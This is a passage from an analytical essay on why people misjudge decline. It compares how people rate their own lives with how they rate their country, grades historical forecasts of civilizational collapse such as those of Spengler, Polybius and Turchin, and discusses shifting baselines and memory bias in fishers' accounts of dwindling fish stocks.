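Knowing more about one's own life than about other people's cannot by itself produce the gap, because ignorance of others is no reason to think badly of them. A happy South Korean who knew nothing about other South Koreans could reasonably assume they were like her and guess that most were happy, so a lower guess must have another cause.

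Ritchie and Harford both think the news does this. The Federal Reserve's survey fits their view, since people rate the local economy between their own finances and the national economy, and most of them know more at first hand about the local economy than the national one. Opinions about crime fit too. Ritchie reports that 49 percent of Americans call crime in the country extremely or very serious, but only 12 percent say so of crime in their own area. Both groups could be right, because serious crime could be concentrated in the places where that 12 percent live, and people elsewhere could reasonably call it a serious national problem.

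There is good evidence that people are too optimistic about their own futures. According to Our World in Data, newlyweds dismiss the possibility of divorce, although roughly 40 percent of marriages in the United Kingdom end in it, and most smokers underestimate their own risk of cancer. Harford describes research by the economist Johannes Spinnewijn, who found that job seekers were on the whole too optimistic about finding work. But this optimism is a poor explanation for changes in the gap between how people rate their own lives and how they rate society. In the Federal Reserve's survey, people's ratings of their own finances stayed nearly constant while their ratings of the national economy fell by half.

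Spinnewijn's finding also complicates the suggestion that people are hopeful about their own lives because they feel in control of them. Ritchie cites a British survey in which 72 percent disagreed that they could influence national decisions and 56 percent disagreed about local ones. Yet the job seekers underestimated how much their own efforts could achieve and were still too hopeful about the outcome, so a weak sense of control evidently doesn't always make people pessimistic.

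Partisanship explains some of the gap, as it does the swings in Americans' moral ratings, but supporters of the governing party show a gap too. Brookings' figures imply that about 92 percent of Republicans were satisfied with their personal lives in January 2026, when a Republican was in the White House. PRRI found that 43 percent of Republicans thought the country was on the wrong track, up from 24 percent a year earlier. The surveys asked different questions at different times, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

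Politics also affects answers about people's own lives, though less strongly. Republicans were 5 points more satisfied than Democrats with their personal lives in 2016–2017, and 12 points more in 2026. When Gallup asked about "overall quality of life", 42 percent of Democrats were satisfied, against 88 percent of Republicans. Many Democrats were probably thinking of life in the country as a whole, since about twice as many said they were satisfied with their personal lives. Brookings, however, treats the quality-of-life answers as ratings of people's own lives.

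These explanations are compatible, and the surveys cannot show how much each contributes. Researchers could test the news explanation fairly directly by paying some people to avoid national news for several months and checking whether their ratings of the country moved towards their ratings of their own lives.

### Personal and national futures

The gap extends to the future. In *Staying positive in a dystopian future*, Shrikanth, Szpunar and Szpunar (2018) asked 691 participants, across a series of studies, to come up with future events they looked forward to and others they worried about. Americans leaned towards good events for their own future and towards bad ones for their country's. The difference held for the distant future and also appeared among Canadians.

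The task measures what comes to mind, which is not quite the same as what people expect. A person may think of many national worries because she has recently heard about them, yet expect that most will never happen. Conversation may also add to the list, since Li and Szpunar (2020) found in *Collective Future Thinking* that people came up with more worries about their country's future when they discussed it with others.

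Yamashiro and Roediger (2019) found that Americans tend to see their nation as declining from a good past to a neutral present and a bad future. Other American studies have found that people rate future events more favourably than past ones, so the pattern depends partly on how researchers ask the question.

Polls show the same pattern as Shrikanth and colleagues' studies. In December 2025, 59 percent of American adults thought the country's best years were behind it, according to Pew Research Center's *Most Americans think the country's best days are behind us* (2026). In Gallup's *American Optimism Slumps to Record Low*, 59.2 percent expected to have a high-quality life themselves in five years. But that share was 9.1 points lower than in 2020, so people's hopes for themselves can fall too.

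Some personal expectations hardly change. The World Economic Forum's *Local optimism and national pessimism, or why we're all above average* (2018) reports that from 1995 to 2015, around 60 percent of people in the European Union's Eurobarometer surveys expected their own job situation to stay the same. If people's expectations for themselves barely changed even during the 2008 financial crisis, steady personal optimism is weak evidence that nothing is going wrong.

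### "Most people say they are fine, so society is fine"

Some writers use the optimism gap to argue that gloom about society is a mistake. Pinker cites it in a chapter on why Americans are not happier. Psychiatric Times' *Why aren't we Americans as happy as we should be* objects that Americans' sadness and anxiety have legitimate sources. Harford concedes that Britain could have a bad year while most Britons have a good one, but he considers a glitch in people's thinking more likely.

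People's contentment with their own lives is the strongest evidence of a healthy society when what is being judged happens to people individually and pollsters can reach nearly all of them. National happiness is a good example, because it consists of the happiness of individuals. Everyday kindness is another. If nearly nine in ten people say others treated them with respect yesterday, that is strong evidence against the idea that most people are now rude.

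The inference fails when a minority bears the harm. Suppose 100 people in a town each rate their lives at 7 out of 10. A factory closes, and ten of them lose their jobs and drop to 2. The other ninety stay at 7, but the town's average falls to 6.5. Even if each of the ninety gained half a point, the average would still fall, to 6.95, because they would gain 45 points together and the other ten would lose 50. All ninety could then truthfully say that they were better off and that the town, on average, was worse off.

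A milder version of this happened in the Federal Reserve's survey. The share of adults whose finances were at least okay was 73 percent in both 2024 and 2025. But it fell from 65 to 60 percent among Black adults and from 47 to 41 percent among those who had not finished high school, while it rose from 77 to 79 percent among white adults. Satisfaction also varies widely within the European Union. In spring 2026, 83 percent of people there were satisfied with their quality of life, compared with only 40 percent of those who struggled to pay their bills most of the time, according to Europe Direct's *EU-wide survey* (2026).

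Pollsters can find such losses by reporting results for separate groups, provided the people harmed can still be surveyed. Household surveys usually miss prisoners and people sleeping on the street, and they can't include people who have died. A disease that killed one adult in a hundred could leave the next year's life satisfaction results almost unchanged.

Satisfaction with one's own life is also weak evidence about the state of public goods, which people share and which nobody can easily be kept from using, such as clean air or honest courts. Most people don't need a court in any given year, so if judges started taking bribes, nearly everybody would still report a satisfactory personal life until they had a dispute with someone richer. In January 2026 only 12 percent of Democrats, 24 percent of independents and 52 percent of Republicans were satisfied with the American system of government.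 People's satisfaction with their personal lives can't show whether those ratings are too low or too high.

People's accounts of their own lives show even less about a danger that has not yet struck. Suppose a town lies below a weakened dam that has a 1 in 20 chance of bursting each year. The dam has about a 60 percent chance (0.95¹⁰) of lasting ten years, so most such towns would get through the decade without a flood, and their residents would report every year that they were fine. Asking them whether they expected a flood would not help much either if they underestimated their own risk, as smokers do.

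## Theories of civilizational decline as forecasts

Asking people about their own lives is a poor way to learn about a disaster that has not happened yet. Some historians and philosophers have tried to foresee such disasters by working out how civilizations rise and fall, and many concluded that their own civilization was falling. Some of their theories predict what will happen next, which most complaints about neighbours or children do not.

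### Four kinds of theory

In a golden-age theory, the best time came at the beginning. The Greek poet Hesiod described a golden race of humans who lived without toil. Silver and bronze races followed, then a better race of heroes who fought at Troy, and finally his own race of iron. He foretold that children would dishonour their parents, and that Zeus would destroy the iron race too, once babies were born with grey hair.

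In a cyclical theory, societies pass through stages in a fixed order and then start again. The Greek historian Polybius, writing in the second century BCE, applied this to governments. A king's heirs become tyrants, and the leading citizens overthrow them and rule well. Their children become greedy, so the people overthrow them and set up a democracy. After a few generations, demagogues corrupt it into mob rule, which lasts until a single ruler takes over. Polybius thought Rome's mixed constitution slowed this process but would not stop it. He thought a careful observer might be wrong about the timing but would rarely mistake the stage a state had reached.

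The German writer Oswald Spengler compared cultures to living things that age and die. In *The Decline of The West*, Spengler (1922) described the West's future as strictly limited in duration and largely calculable from earlier cases. He thought that each culture flourishes for about a thousand years, then loses its creativity and hardens into what he called a "civilization". He placed the modern West at the same stage as late Rome.

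Edward Gibbon's history of the Roman Empire (1776–1788) is the classic account of decline through loss of virtue. Gibbon argued that Roman citizens lost their public spirit and left their defence to foreign mercenaries. A society that declines for this reason could recover if its citizens reformed, whereas the ageing Spengler described is irreversible. Gibbon did not expect modern Europe to repeat Rome's fall, partly because barbarians would have to become civilized before they could build the weapons to conquer it.

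The historian Arthur Herman traced the modern versions of these ideas in *The Idea of Decline in Western History* (1997). He wrote that intellectuals had been "predicting the imminent collapse of Western civilization" for more than 150 years. He also distinguished pessimists who fear that their civilization will destroy itself from those who think it deserves to be destroyed.

Herman's book is a better guide to who influenced whom than to who was right. It covers writers from nineteenth-century racial theorists to modern environmentalists, who share a pessimistic outlook but make very different claims. Warnings about carbon dioxide depend on measurements, while the theory that racial mixing ruins civilizations never had sound measurements behind it. Herman also chose his writers because they were pessimists, so his selection can't show how often pessimists are right. And the 150 years he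 covers include two world wars, which a European pessimist of 1910 could fairly count as support for his view.

### What a forecast needs before anyone can score it

To score a forecast, we need a quantity, a date and a threshold. "America is in decline" has none of these. "By 2040, the United States will have less than a fifth of the world's income" has all three, but the forecaster also needs to specify how to adjust income for prices, because by some methods the American share is already below a fifth.

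The forecaster also has to choose the measure in advance. Suppose there are eight independent measures of how a society is doing, and each has an even chance of getting worse over the next decade. The chance that at least one gets worse is 1 − 0.5⁸, or more than 99 percent, so a forecaster who predicts decline and picks the measure afterwards will almost always find one that seems to confirm his forecast.

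A correct forecast deserves more credit if it was surprising. Anyone who predicts a recession within 30 years will almost certainly be right, but the prediction is uninformative. A fair test compares a forecast with the result of a simple rule, such as assuming that the recent trend will continue.

### Spengler's dates and Nordau's diagnosis

Spengler gave more dates than most theorists of decline. He expected money to dominate politics from 1800 to 2000, under the name of democracy. From 2000 to 2200, force would replace money as the basis of power, and strongmen would rule with growing brutality. After 2200, even the institutions of empire would weaken, and the West would fall prey to younger peoples.

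Nobody can yet say whether Spengler was right about democracy, because he expected a gradual change lasting until 2200 and did not specify how far it should have gone by 2026. His forecast would have looked right in 1942, when dictators ruled most of Europe, though that was early by his own timetable, and wrong in 2000, when most of Europe was democratic.

Spengler's forecast about armies is easier to check. He expected the mass armies of his day to give way gradually to professional volunteer forces of "hundreds of thousands" instead of millions. Within two generations, he thought, these soldiers would impose their will on everyone who preferred a comfortable life. Mass armies instead grew enormously in the Second World War. The United States ended conscription in 1973 and France in 2001, so he was right about the eventual direction but wrong about the next few decades. The American armed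 forces still number more than a million, and the volunteer armies of the United States, Britain and France answer to elected governments.

When a forecast has no threshold for success, whether it came true depends on who is judging. *Oswald Spengler's Decline of the West*, a centenary review posted on a defence forum, counts as correct his claim that fine art was finished as a Western tradition. An admirer of Picasso would presumably disagree, and Spengler left no test that could settle the question.

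Max Nordau, a Hungarian-born doctor and journalist, described the loss of virtue as an illness in *Degeneration* (1892). He thought that railways, newspapers and city life had exhausted people's nerves, and he found symptoms in the work of Wagner, Ibsen and Tolstoy. He inferred the illness from art he disliked and had no independent way to count degenerates, so nobody could check whether their numbers were rising.

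Nordau's prediction for the end of the twentieth century was hopeful. He expected the sick to die out and the rest to adapt until they could read huge amounts of news, answer the telephone constantly and spend half their time in trains or flying machines without coming to harm. He was roughly right about how people would live, but he didn't say how to measure the harm.

### American declinism

In *The U.S.: Decline or Renewal?*, the American political scientist Samuel Huntington (1988) wrote that the United States had reached the peak of its fifth wave of declinism since the 1950s. He linked the waves to events such as the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, the Vietnam War, the oil crisis and the economic rise of Japan. His count depends on where one wave ends and the next begins. In 2011, Thomas Friedman and Michael Mandelbaum also said that America was in its fifth wave, but they grouped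 the earlier ones differently.

Some of the claims made during these waves were specific enough to check, and several were badly wrong. Phenomenal World's *Histories of Decline* (2026) reports that various experts around 1960 said the Soviet Union had thousands of intercontinental missiles, about a hundred times the CIA's estimate, which itself proved too high. In the 1970s, the economist Charles Kindleberger declared that the dollar was finished as international money, but it is still the world's main reserve currency.

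The 1988 wave of predictions about American decline owed much to the historian Paul Kennedy, who argued that great powers decline when their military commitments outgrow their economies. Many Americans expected Japan to benefit. Instead, according to the history site Bunk, the Soviet Union fell, Japan stagnated and American power rose in comparison.

It would have been right to make the more modest forecast, in 1988, that the American share of world income would shrink over the next quarter of a century, even if the forecaster had expected the wrong country to gain. According to the economist Jeffrey Sachs, that share fell from 24.6 percent in 1980 to 19.1 percent in 2011. But the share can fall while American incomes rise, so its decline would not have meant that Americans were becoming poorer.

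Warnings can also prevent what they predict. Huntington argued that fear of decline pushes Americans into reforms that keep the country strong. The Sputnik scare fits his argument, because it helped bring about more public investment and military spending before the boom of the 1960s. The fear of Japan fits less well, since Japan's growth faltered for reasons unrelated to American reforms. His argument is hard to test as a general claim, because a supporter could credit the warnings if America stays strong and blame too little public worry if it weakens.

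Phenomenal World describes something close to a test of Huntington's view that worrying about decline helps prevent it. Crisis talk largely disappeared from American politics in the late 1990s. Manufacturing output, which had more than doubled between 1975 and 2000, then declined slightly over the next 25 years. This fits Huntington's view, but it is a single case, and competition from China is an obvious alternative explanation.

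A forecaster can avoid much of this difficulty by making the warning conditional, for example by predicting that a country's debt will exceed a certain level by 2040 unless it raises taxes. If the country raises taxes, the forecast counts as neither right nor wrong.

El-Din (2003), in *Huntington’s Shift to the Declinist Camp*, argues that Huntington joined the declinists after the Cold War and that moral decline had always been his main concern. Moral decline is harder to measure than relative economic power, because the standards for judging it change.

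### Turchin's forecast for 2010–2020

In 2010, Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, wrote in the journal *Nature* that the next decade was "likely to be a period of growing instability" in the United States and western Europe. Turchin and Korotayev (2020) checked this forecast in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* and concluded that it had been accurate.

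The theory behind it compares revolutions to earthquakes. Nobody can predict the event that sets off an upheaval, but the pressure builds slowly enough to measure. Turchin's index of political stress multiplies three quantities:

- **Popular discontent** is 1/*w*, multiplied by the share of people living in cities and the share aged 20 to 29. Here *w* is the typical wage divided by national income per head, so discontent grows when wages lag behind the economy.
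- **Competition among elites** is (1/*ε*) × (*e*/*s*). Here *ε* is the average elite income divided by national income per head, *e* is the elite's share of the population, and *s* is the share of people with government jobs. Competition grows when too many people pursue too few positions.
- **Weakness of the state** is the national debt divided by national income, multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government.

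Because the index multiplies its three parts, moderate changes in each can produce a large change in the total. Suppose relative wages fall by 20 percent, which raises discontent by a factor of 1.25, and competition among elites grows by a factor of 1.2. Suppose also that debt rises from 60 to 90 percent of national income and distrust from 60 to 80 percent. State weakness, which is debt multiplied by distrust, then doubles from 0.36 to 0.72. The index triples, although none of its three parts has more than doubled. The distrust figure comes from opinion polls, so the index depends partly on the public's own complaints.

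To check the forecast, Turchin and Korotayev counted peaceful anti-government demonstrations of at least 100 people and riots involving more than 100. Both became roughly ten times as frequent in the United States after 2010, and the pattern was the same in Britain. There were also increases in France, Italy and Spain. The analysis used data up to 2018 and was finished by January 2020, so it did not depend on the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd that May.

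The forecast was clearly more accurate than simply assuming the trend would continue. By 2010, collective violence had been falling for 25 to 40 years, depending on the country, and some well-known writers thought it would stay low.

The forecast gave a date but was vague about what would be measured and what level would count as "instability". Turchin and Korotayev chose two of the eight categories in their archive after most of the decade had passed. This was sensible because revolutions and purges are too rare in rich democracies to show a trend. Still, peaceful demonstrations in the United States outnumbered riots by five to one after 2010, whereas riots had dominated in the 1960s. Someone who expected "instability" to mean violence would therefore rate the forecast lower.

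Turchin and Korotayev compared their archive with an independent record of American political violence and found similar broad trends, but the comparison ends in 2010, just before the rise they wanted to measure. Better reporting of small protests could explain part of a tenfold increase from very low numbers, though probably not all of it.

Even a real increase supports the theory only weakly. According to Time, Turchin also found that American turmoil had peaked about every 50 years since 1870, so he could have predicted a peak in 2020 without any index of wages or debt. The five countries had earlier peaks at different times, but unrest rose in all of them after 2010. Similar pressures may have built up in each country, or a shared cause, such as the 2008 financial crisis or the spread of social media, may have set off the protests. Turchin and Korotayev acknowledge that countries so closely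 connected are not independent tests.

### The Ottoman decline

The Ottoman Empire was long the standard example of a civilization whose people knew it was declining. From the late sixteenth century onwards, its officials wrote books of advice to the sultan describing the reign of Suleiman the Magnificent (1520–1566) as a time of justice and order. They complained that the government sold offices, that commoners were entering the elite, that palace women had too much influence, and that land revenues meant for cavalrymen were going to other people.

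European historians believed these officials. Joseph von Hammer-Purgstall, who could read their books in Turkish, adopted the idea of decline from them in the nineteenth century. Bernard Lewis published the best-known modern version in 1958, describing incompetent sultans, a corrupt bureaucracy and an army that had fallen behind Europe's. The officials seemed to have been right, since the empire lost wars and finally collapsed after the First World War.

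From the 1970s onwards, historians looked more closely at the critics and the empire. Mustafa Âlî, one of the most famous, was bitter because he had failed to win promotion. Writers had complained about their own times even during Suleiman's reign, which later critics remembered as the golden age. *Genres of Power* (Ferguson 2010) quotes the historian Douglas Howard's criticism that scholars had used the treatises "as they would archival documents", without noticing how literary they were.

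Other records gave a different picture of the army in particular:

| Supposed sign of decline | What later research found |
|---|---|
| The old cavalry system broke down | The government was replacing cavalry with infantry armed with muskets, who made up 50 to 60 percent of the army by the 1690s, as in the rival Habsburg army |
| Elite soldiers became traders and lost their discipline | They had been trading since the fifteenth century, when the army was winning |
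| The empire fell behind in weapons | It made all its own gunpowder until the late eighteenth century, and its army roughly matched its rivals until the 1760s |

Most specialists now reject the idea that the Ottoman Empire declined continuously after Suleiman. The empire went through crises in the late sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, but Palomar College's *Ottoman Crisis and Adaptation, 1566-1768* explains that the government reformed its institutions and the empire thrived well into the eighteenth century. Its army fell behind only after a long peace on its western front between 1740 and 1768, nearly two centuries after the first complaints of decline. During that peace, it missed the advances that European armies made in the Seven Years' War.

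The historian Pál Fodor, by contrast, argued in 1986 that the Ottoman Empire's disintegration was plainly irreversible by 1683, and that the advice writers were partly to blame because they offered thousand-year-old remedies. Ferguson takes almost the opposite view, that writing about decline was a way of promoting reform and helped the empire survive. This resembles Huntington's argument about America and is just as hard to prove.

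The Ottoman officials were right about some of the changes around them, such as commoners rising in status and money changing the old order based on land. But their own rank depended on that order, so they described the changes as corruption, and later historians mistook their judgment for fact. The agreement between Ottoman and European accounts added little evidence, because the Europeans had taken the idea of decline from the Ottomans. Counts of soldiers and gunpowder were better evidence because they didn't depend on the officials' judgment.

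### Warnings that came in time

Some societies do decline, and some of their members notice early. Polybius expected prosperity to turn Roman politics into a struggle for office and finally into mob rule. About a century later, the Republic collapsed in civil wars and Augustus became Rome's sole ruler. Polybius foresaw much of this process while Rome was still winning nearly everywhere, though he did not say when it would happen.

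Martín González de Cellorigo, a lawyer in Valladolid, warned in 1600 that Spain was in decline, and over the following decades Castile lost population and Spain lost much of its power in Europe. He was one of the *arbitristas*, reformers who wrote what the economic historian Jan de Vries calls "mountains of tracts". De Vries adds that the declining economies of the time inspired crackpots as well as reformers, so judging the whole group by its best member would be misleading.

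Polybius and Cellorigo are well known partly because their societies did decline. Suppose 200 writers in different countries each predict that their own state will fall within 50 years, and ten of the states do. Later historians of those states will find the ten correct predictions, but few people will study the other 190, so such predictions will look much more reliable than their 5 percent success rate warrants.

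The same bias affects which events historians remember. Linda Darling, a historian of the Ottoman Empire, points out that because we know how the empire ended, we see its early difficulties as causes of its fall and overlook its successes.

People who mock predictions of national collapse can put too much weight on the ones that failed. Americans can list failed predictions of their country's collapse because the country still exists, but every state that fell had also survived all the earlier warnings. The American Interest's *Same Old Songs* (2009) made this point during the financial crisis, citing Wall Street's warning that past performance is no guarantee of future results. America could recover after 1988 partly because its rivals were weaker than they looked. China has a far larger population than Japan or the Soviet Union had, so the failure of the earlier predictions is weak evidence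 about a prediction involving China.

A warning also can't be proved wrong before its date. Suppose someone predicted in 1990 that a country would lose half its farmland to drought by 2050. If the country has lost only a little by 2026, she could still be right. The small loss would count against her if she had also predicted a much larger one by 2026, which is a good reason to ask forecasters for predictions at intermediate dates.

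### How the gradable forecasts did

| Forecast | What could be checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hesiod: the iron race will perish | A sign (grey-haired babies), but no date | Cannot be graded |
| Polybius: Rome will decay into mob rule, then one-man rule | The order of governments, but no date | Largely right |
| Spengler: strongmen will rule the West | Dates (2000–2200), but no threshold | Cannot be graded yet |
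| Spengler: small volunteer armies will replace mass armies and dominate society | Size, recruitment and a rough date | Right about recruitment, but late; wrong about dominance |
| Nordau: nervous illness is spreading | No independent measure | Cannot be graded |
| American experts: the Soviets have thousands of missiles | A number and a date | Wrong |
| Turchin: instability will grow in 2010–2020 | A date; measures chosen later | Right about the direction |

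Golden-age and virtue theories are the hardest to test because nobody kept a record of virtue. They can be tested only when someone replaces virtue with something countable, such as the share of mercenaries in an army. Theories of cycles and ageing are easier to test if they specify an order of events or a date, though the author of a theory with a two-century cycle will not live to see whether its forecast fails.

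The forecasts that can be checked have had mixed results, and there are far too few of them to estimate a success rate. Turchin's forecast, the most careful of the successful ones, covered ten years and a few kinds of event. It predicted more unrest, not the end of a civilization, so its success is almost no evidence for Spengler's theory.

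## Shifting baselines and how people can also miss a decline

A real decline can continue for generations with little complaint, because the people alive at the end never saw how things were at the start. The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly named this shifting baseline syndrome in 1995. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of its career as natural and measured losses from there. The stocks had shrunk by the time the next generation began work, and it took the smaller stocks as natural.

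In this account, the profession would underestimate the total loss even if every scientist forgot nothing and correctly measured the losses during her own career.

### Three generations of fishers

The best-known case comes from Mexico's Gulf of California, where Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005) interviewed 108 fishers of three generations. Old fishers named about five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as young fishers did. On their best day, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper, a large predatory fish, as young fishers had on theirs. Few young fishers knew that large fish had once been common or that waters near the shore had been productive, although older fishers could remember both.

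Comparing best days exaggerates the difference somewhat. Someone who has fished for 40 years has had four times as many chances of an exceptional catch as someone who has fished for 10. If the stock has not changed and the logarithm of a day's catch follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the extra days raise the expected best catch by roughly half, which is far less than a factor of 25.

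The young fishers had noticed a decline, and Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues found no sign that they had experienced slower losses than the old fishers. But the young fishers missed the losses that came before they started fishing.

Fishers elsewhere give similar accounts. In Arraial do Cabo, Brazil, 73 percent of the older fishermen who used beach nets recognised one species of shark as overexploited, but beginners believed it was naturally rare there, according to *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*. Some fish that people there once ignored or used as bait are now their main catch. Mongabay's *Shifting baselines in Cabo Verde after 50 years of declining fish stocks* (2024) reports that young fishers and fishmongers in the West African island state do not fully realise how much catches have shrunk.

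### What counts as proof

Sarah Papworth and colleagues (2009) set two conditions for proving that baselines have shifted. Biological data must confirm a real change, and people's perceptions of that change must differ by age or experience. A difference in perception between old and young fishers is therefore not enough on its own. Papworth and colleagues also distinguished generational amnesia, in which young people never learn what the past was like, from personal amnesia, in which people who lived through a change forget it and believe that things were always as they are now.

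British birds suit such a test because volunteers have counted them for decades. Papworth and colleagues compared people's beliefs with 20 years of survey data and found that older people were better at naming the species that used to be most common. *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (Jones, Turvey and colleagues, 2020) also found evidence of generational amnesia in the British public. Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020) adds that older participants were more likely to know how house sparrows and tree pipits were declining, and more likely to support protecting them. This did not hold for the cuckoo, the third species the researchers asked about.

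Other tests have found little or no evidence of shifting baselines. *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental managers?* found that experience had no significant effect on how abundant participants thought six species currently were or should be. The effects were too small to matter much in practice, even if a larger sample had made them significant. Researchers in Barcelona compared fishers' perceptions of six marine species with scientific stock assessments and found no significant discrepancy.

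Both of these groups work with the species, and environmental managers may be able to look up old counts. That might protect them from an error the general public makes, but the Mexican fishers also worked with fish every day. The syndrome clearly occurs in some places, but researchers cannot assume it occurs elsewhere without checking.

### Fishers who overstate past catches

Papworth's first condition matters because memory can make the accounts of older and younger people differ even where nothing has declined. *Shifting baselines and memory illusions* (Daw, 2010) discusses a study that estimated changes in seahorse numbers from interviews and logbooks. The fisher who had worked longest perceived the greatest decline. Generational amnesia could explain this if the others had started too late to see the early losses. A memory illusion (a false recollection of past events) could also explain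 it if a few very large catches dominated that fisher's memories. Estimates of the seahorses' extinction risk differed greatly depending on such assumptions.

Catches are especially easy to misremember because most days are ordinary and a few are spectacular. Scientists usually take the logarithm of each catch before looking for a trend, so that the spectacular days do not dominate the result. Daw asks whether the human brain can do anything similar.

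He also lists ways fishers with perfect memories could be wrong about how many fish there are. Better equipment hides a decline, because catches hold up while the fish become scarcer. Travelling further to find fish can also hide it. Crowding exaggerates a decline, because boats that get in each other's way catch less.

Daw called for large studies comparing people's memories with objective records. Thurstan, Buckley and colleagues did this for fishing in *Setting the Record Straight* (2015). They asked fishers in Queensland, Australia, to recall good, typical and poor daily catches from different periods of their careers. They asked for logbooks only at the end of the interview, so nobody could look up the answers beforehand. Of about 250 fishers, 74 provided usable records, the earliest from 1964.

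The fishers remembered good and poor days fairly well, even after decades. A "good" catch typically beat 89 percent of the catches in that fisher's logbook for the same period, and a "poor" one beat 18 percent. Neither figure changed significantly with time. But they tended to overstate their typical catches. For the past year, their recollections averaged 10.8 percent above the true mean, though that figure is imprecise and could be zero. The overstatement grew by 0.65 percentage points for every year that had passed.

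Overstatement creates a false trend only if it grows with the age of the catch. A fisher who overstates every catch by 10.8 percent, past and present, will get the proportional change right. But a typical catch from 40 years ago would be overstated by 10.8 + 40 × 0.65, or 36.8 percent. If catches had not changed at all, the fisher would report a drop of 19 percent (1.108/1.368 = 0.81). Over 20 years, the reported drop would be 11 percent. Older fishers would therefore report more decline than younger ones in a stable stock, and an interviewer with no other records could easily mistake this for shifting baselines.

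Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing carefully what they ask and in what order. Daw suggested asking about good, poor and normal catches separately, and Thurstan and colleagues' results support this, since memories of good and poor days did not drift. In *Matching Fishers’ Knowledge and Landing Data to Overcome Data Missing in Small-Scale Fisheries*, interviewers asked about 2003 first, then 1993, then 2013. They avoided chronological order because fishers tend to believe that past catches were always better.

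### How both errors can be true of one person

The research on fishing seems to contradict the research on morality. Young fishers don't report a real decline in fish, while most Americans report a moral decline that probably didn't happen. Neither gloom about change nor forgetting the past can explain both findings alone. Gloomy young fishers should have assumed that the sea used to be fuller, and few people who had forgotten the past would complain about moral decline.

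The contradiction disappears once we separate the years a person remembers from the years before. Memory often makes the remembered years look better than they were, so people overestimate decline within their own lifetimes. They have no memories of earlier times, and many seem to assume those times were much like the earliest years they remember, so they miss any decline that happened then.

Participants in Mastroianni and Gilbert's study 5b showed this pattern, seeing a decline in kindness only after their own birth. If a 65-year-old and a 25-year-old in 2021 both answered like the average participant, the older one would think people became less kind between 1956 and 1996, while the younger one, born in 1996, would think they did not.

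If people became less kind after 1956, the younger person has a shifted baseline and has missed a real decline; otherwise, the older person is under an illusion. Their answers would be the same in either case, so study 5b cannot show which of them is wrong. The evidence against a moral decline has to come from elsewhere, such as the rise in cooperation in American experiments between 1956 and 2017.

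A fish stock that starts at 100 and shrinks by 1 percent a year illustrates both errors. After 120 years it is 100 × 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30, a loss of 70 percent. Someone who is 40 at that point was born in year 80, when the stock was 100 × 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45. In her lifetime it has fallen from 45 to 30, a loss of only 33 percent.

Suppose she remembers the stock at her birth as *m* times its actual size. (Nobody remembers the year of her birth, but this simplification doesn't affect the argument.) She then believes the stock has fallen from 45*m* to 30.

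- If *m* is greater than 1, she overstates the loss during her lifetime.
- If 45*m* is less than 100, she remembers less than the original stock. Since she assumes that nothing changed before she was born, she understates the whole loss.

Both are true for any *m* between 1 and about 2.2. The Queensland figures imply an *m* of about 1.23 (1.368/1.108) for a memory 40 years old. With that value, she believes 46 percent of the fish have gone, which overstates the decline in her own lifetime and greatly understates the decline over the full 120 years.

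The table repeats the calculation for three ages, assuming the exaggeration grows as it did in Queensland. The last column shows what the same people would report if the stock had never changed.

| Age | True loss during lifetime | Loss the person perceives | True loss over 120 years | Perceived loss if the stock were stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 27% | 70% | 11% |
| 40 | 33% | 46% | 70% | 19% |
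| 60 | 45% | 60% | 70% | 26% |

The 60-year-old and the 20-year-old disagree by 33 percentage points. About 27 of those points come from the extra loss the older person has lived through, and the other six come from memory. The 60-year-old has exaggerated the decline in her lifetime but understated how much of the stock is missing. A sceptic who checked her story against 60 years of logbooks would find the exaggeration and might wrongly conclude that the stock was in better shape than she claimed.

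The example assumes that people exaggerate losses within their lifetimes, but they do not always do so. A few participants in Jones and colleagues' study knew fairly well how common birds are today but remembered no change. Prati and Senik found that people on average understate how happy they used to be. Daw points out that year-to-year fluctuations can also keep people from noticing a trend. If *m* is below 1, a person understates the recent loss as well as the older one, and a slow decline can go almost unnoticed.

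### Conduct and things nobody watches

Whether people exaggerate a recent decline or overlook it may depend on what they are judging. Other people's conduct is vivid and provokes strong moral feelings, and the news reports the worst of it every day, so people form the many bad impressions that the BEAM mechanism depends on. They form no impressions of a quantity that nobody watches, and few could say whether their local park has fewer beetles than it did 20 years ago.

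People have reported a false decline in well-known animals and missed a real one in fish that rarely make the news. In Gapminder's test, most people wrongly believed that at least one of three famous threatened animals, including the tiger, had become more endangered. In Brazil, older fishermen named several snappers and groupers as depleted that young spearfishers did not mention. But the two studies asked different people different questions, so publicity is only one possible reason for the contrast.

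Gao and colleagues distinguish errors of omission, in which information never enters memory or is lost, from errors of commission, in which people "know" something false. On this account, people should mostly make errors of omission about quantities they don't watch, and more errors of commission about how people behave. Someone who never heard how many fish there used to be needs the old records, while someone with a distorted memory needs a reason to doubt it.

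Gao and colleagues surveyed 1,018 people in Qunli New Town, a recently built district of Harbin in north-eastern China, about natural habitat, water quality and the number of fish species in the river. They then compared the answers with measurements. In most cases, contact with nature alone did not give people an accurate picture. Those who took an interest in local nature and stayed longer on each visit were more accurate. People who relied on television and other media tended to be less accurate.

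The river also shows how much a trend depends on when someone's experience begins:

| Period | Fish species in the river |
|---|---|
| 1970s | 79 |
| 1990 | 56 |
| 2000 | 34 |
| 2020 | 64 |

The river has nearly twice as many species as it had in 2000 but about a fifth fewer than in the 1970s, so people can correctly see either a rise or a decline, depending on how far back they remember it. Harbin's population quadrupled between 1982 and 2010, and city people largely replaced the villagers in Qunli. A community can therefore lose its baseline when people move, even within a generation.

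Close attention only partly protects people from missing a decline. Fishers look at fish more closely than almost anyone, yet young fishers in the Gulf of California did not know what the sea had been like before their time. Attention could correct their picture of the years they have lived through, but for anything earlier they depend on old records or older people's accounts.

Shifting baselines also differ from the drop in standards that Moynihan described. People can lower their standards even when they know that things have got worse, but the beginners in Brazil did not know that they had.

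### Predictions that could prove it wrong

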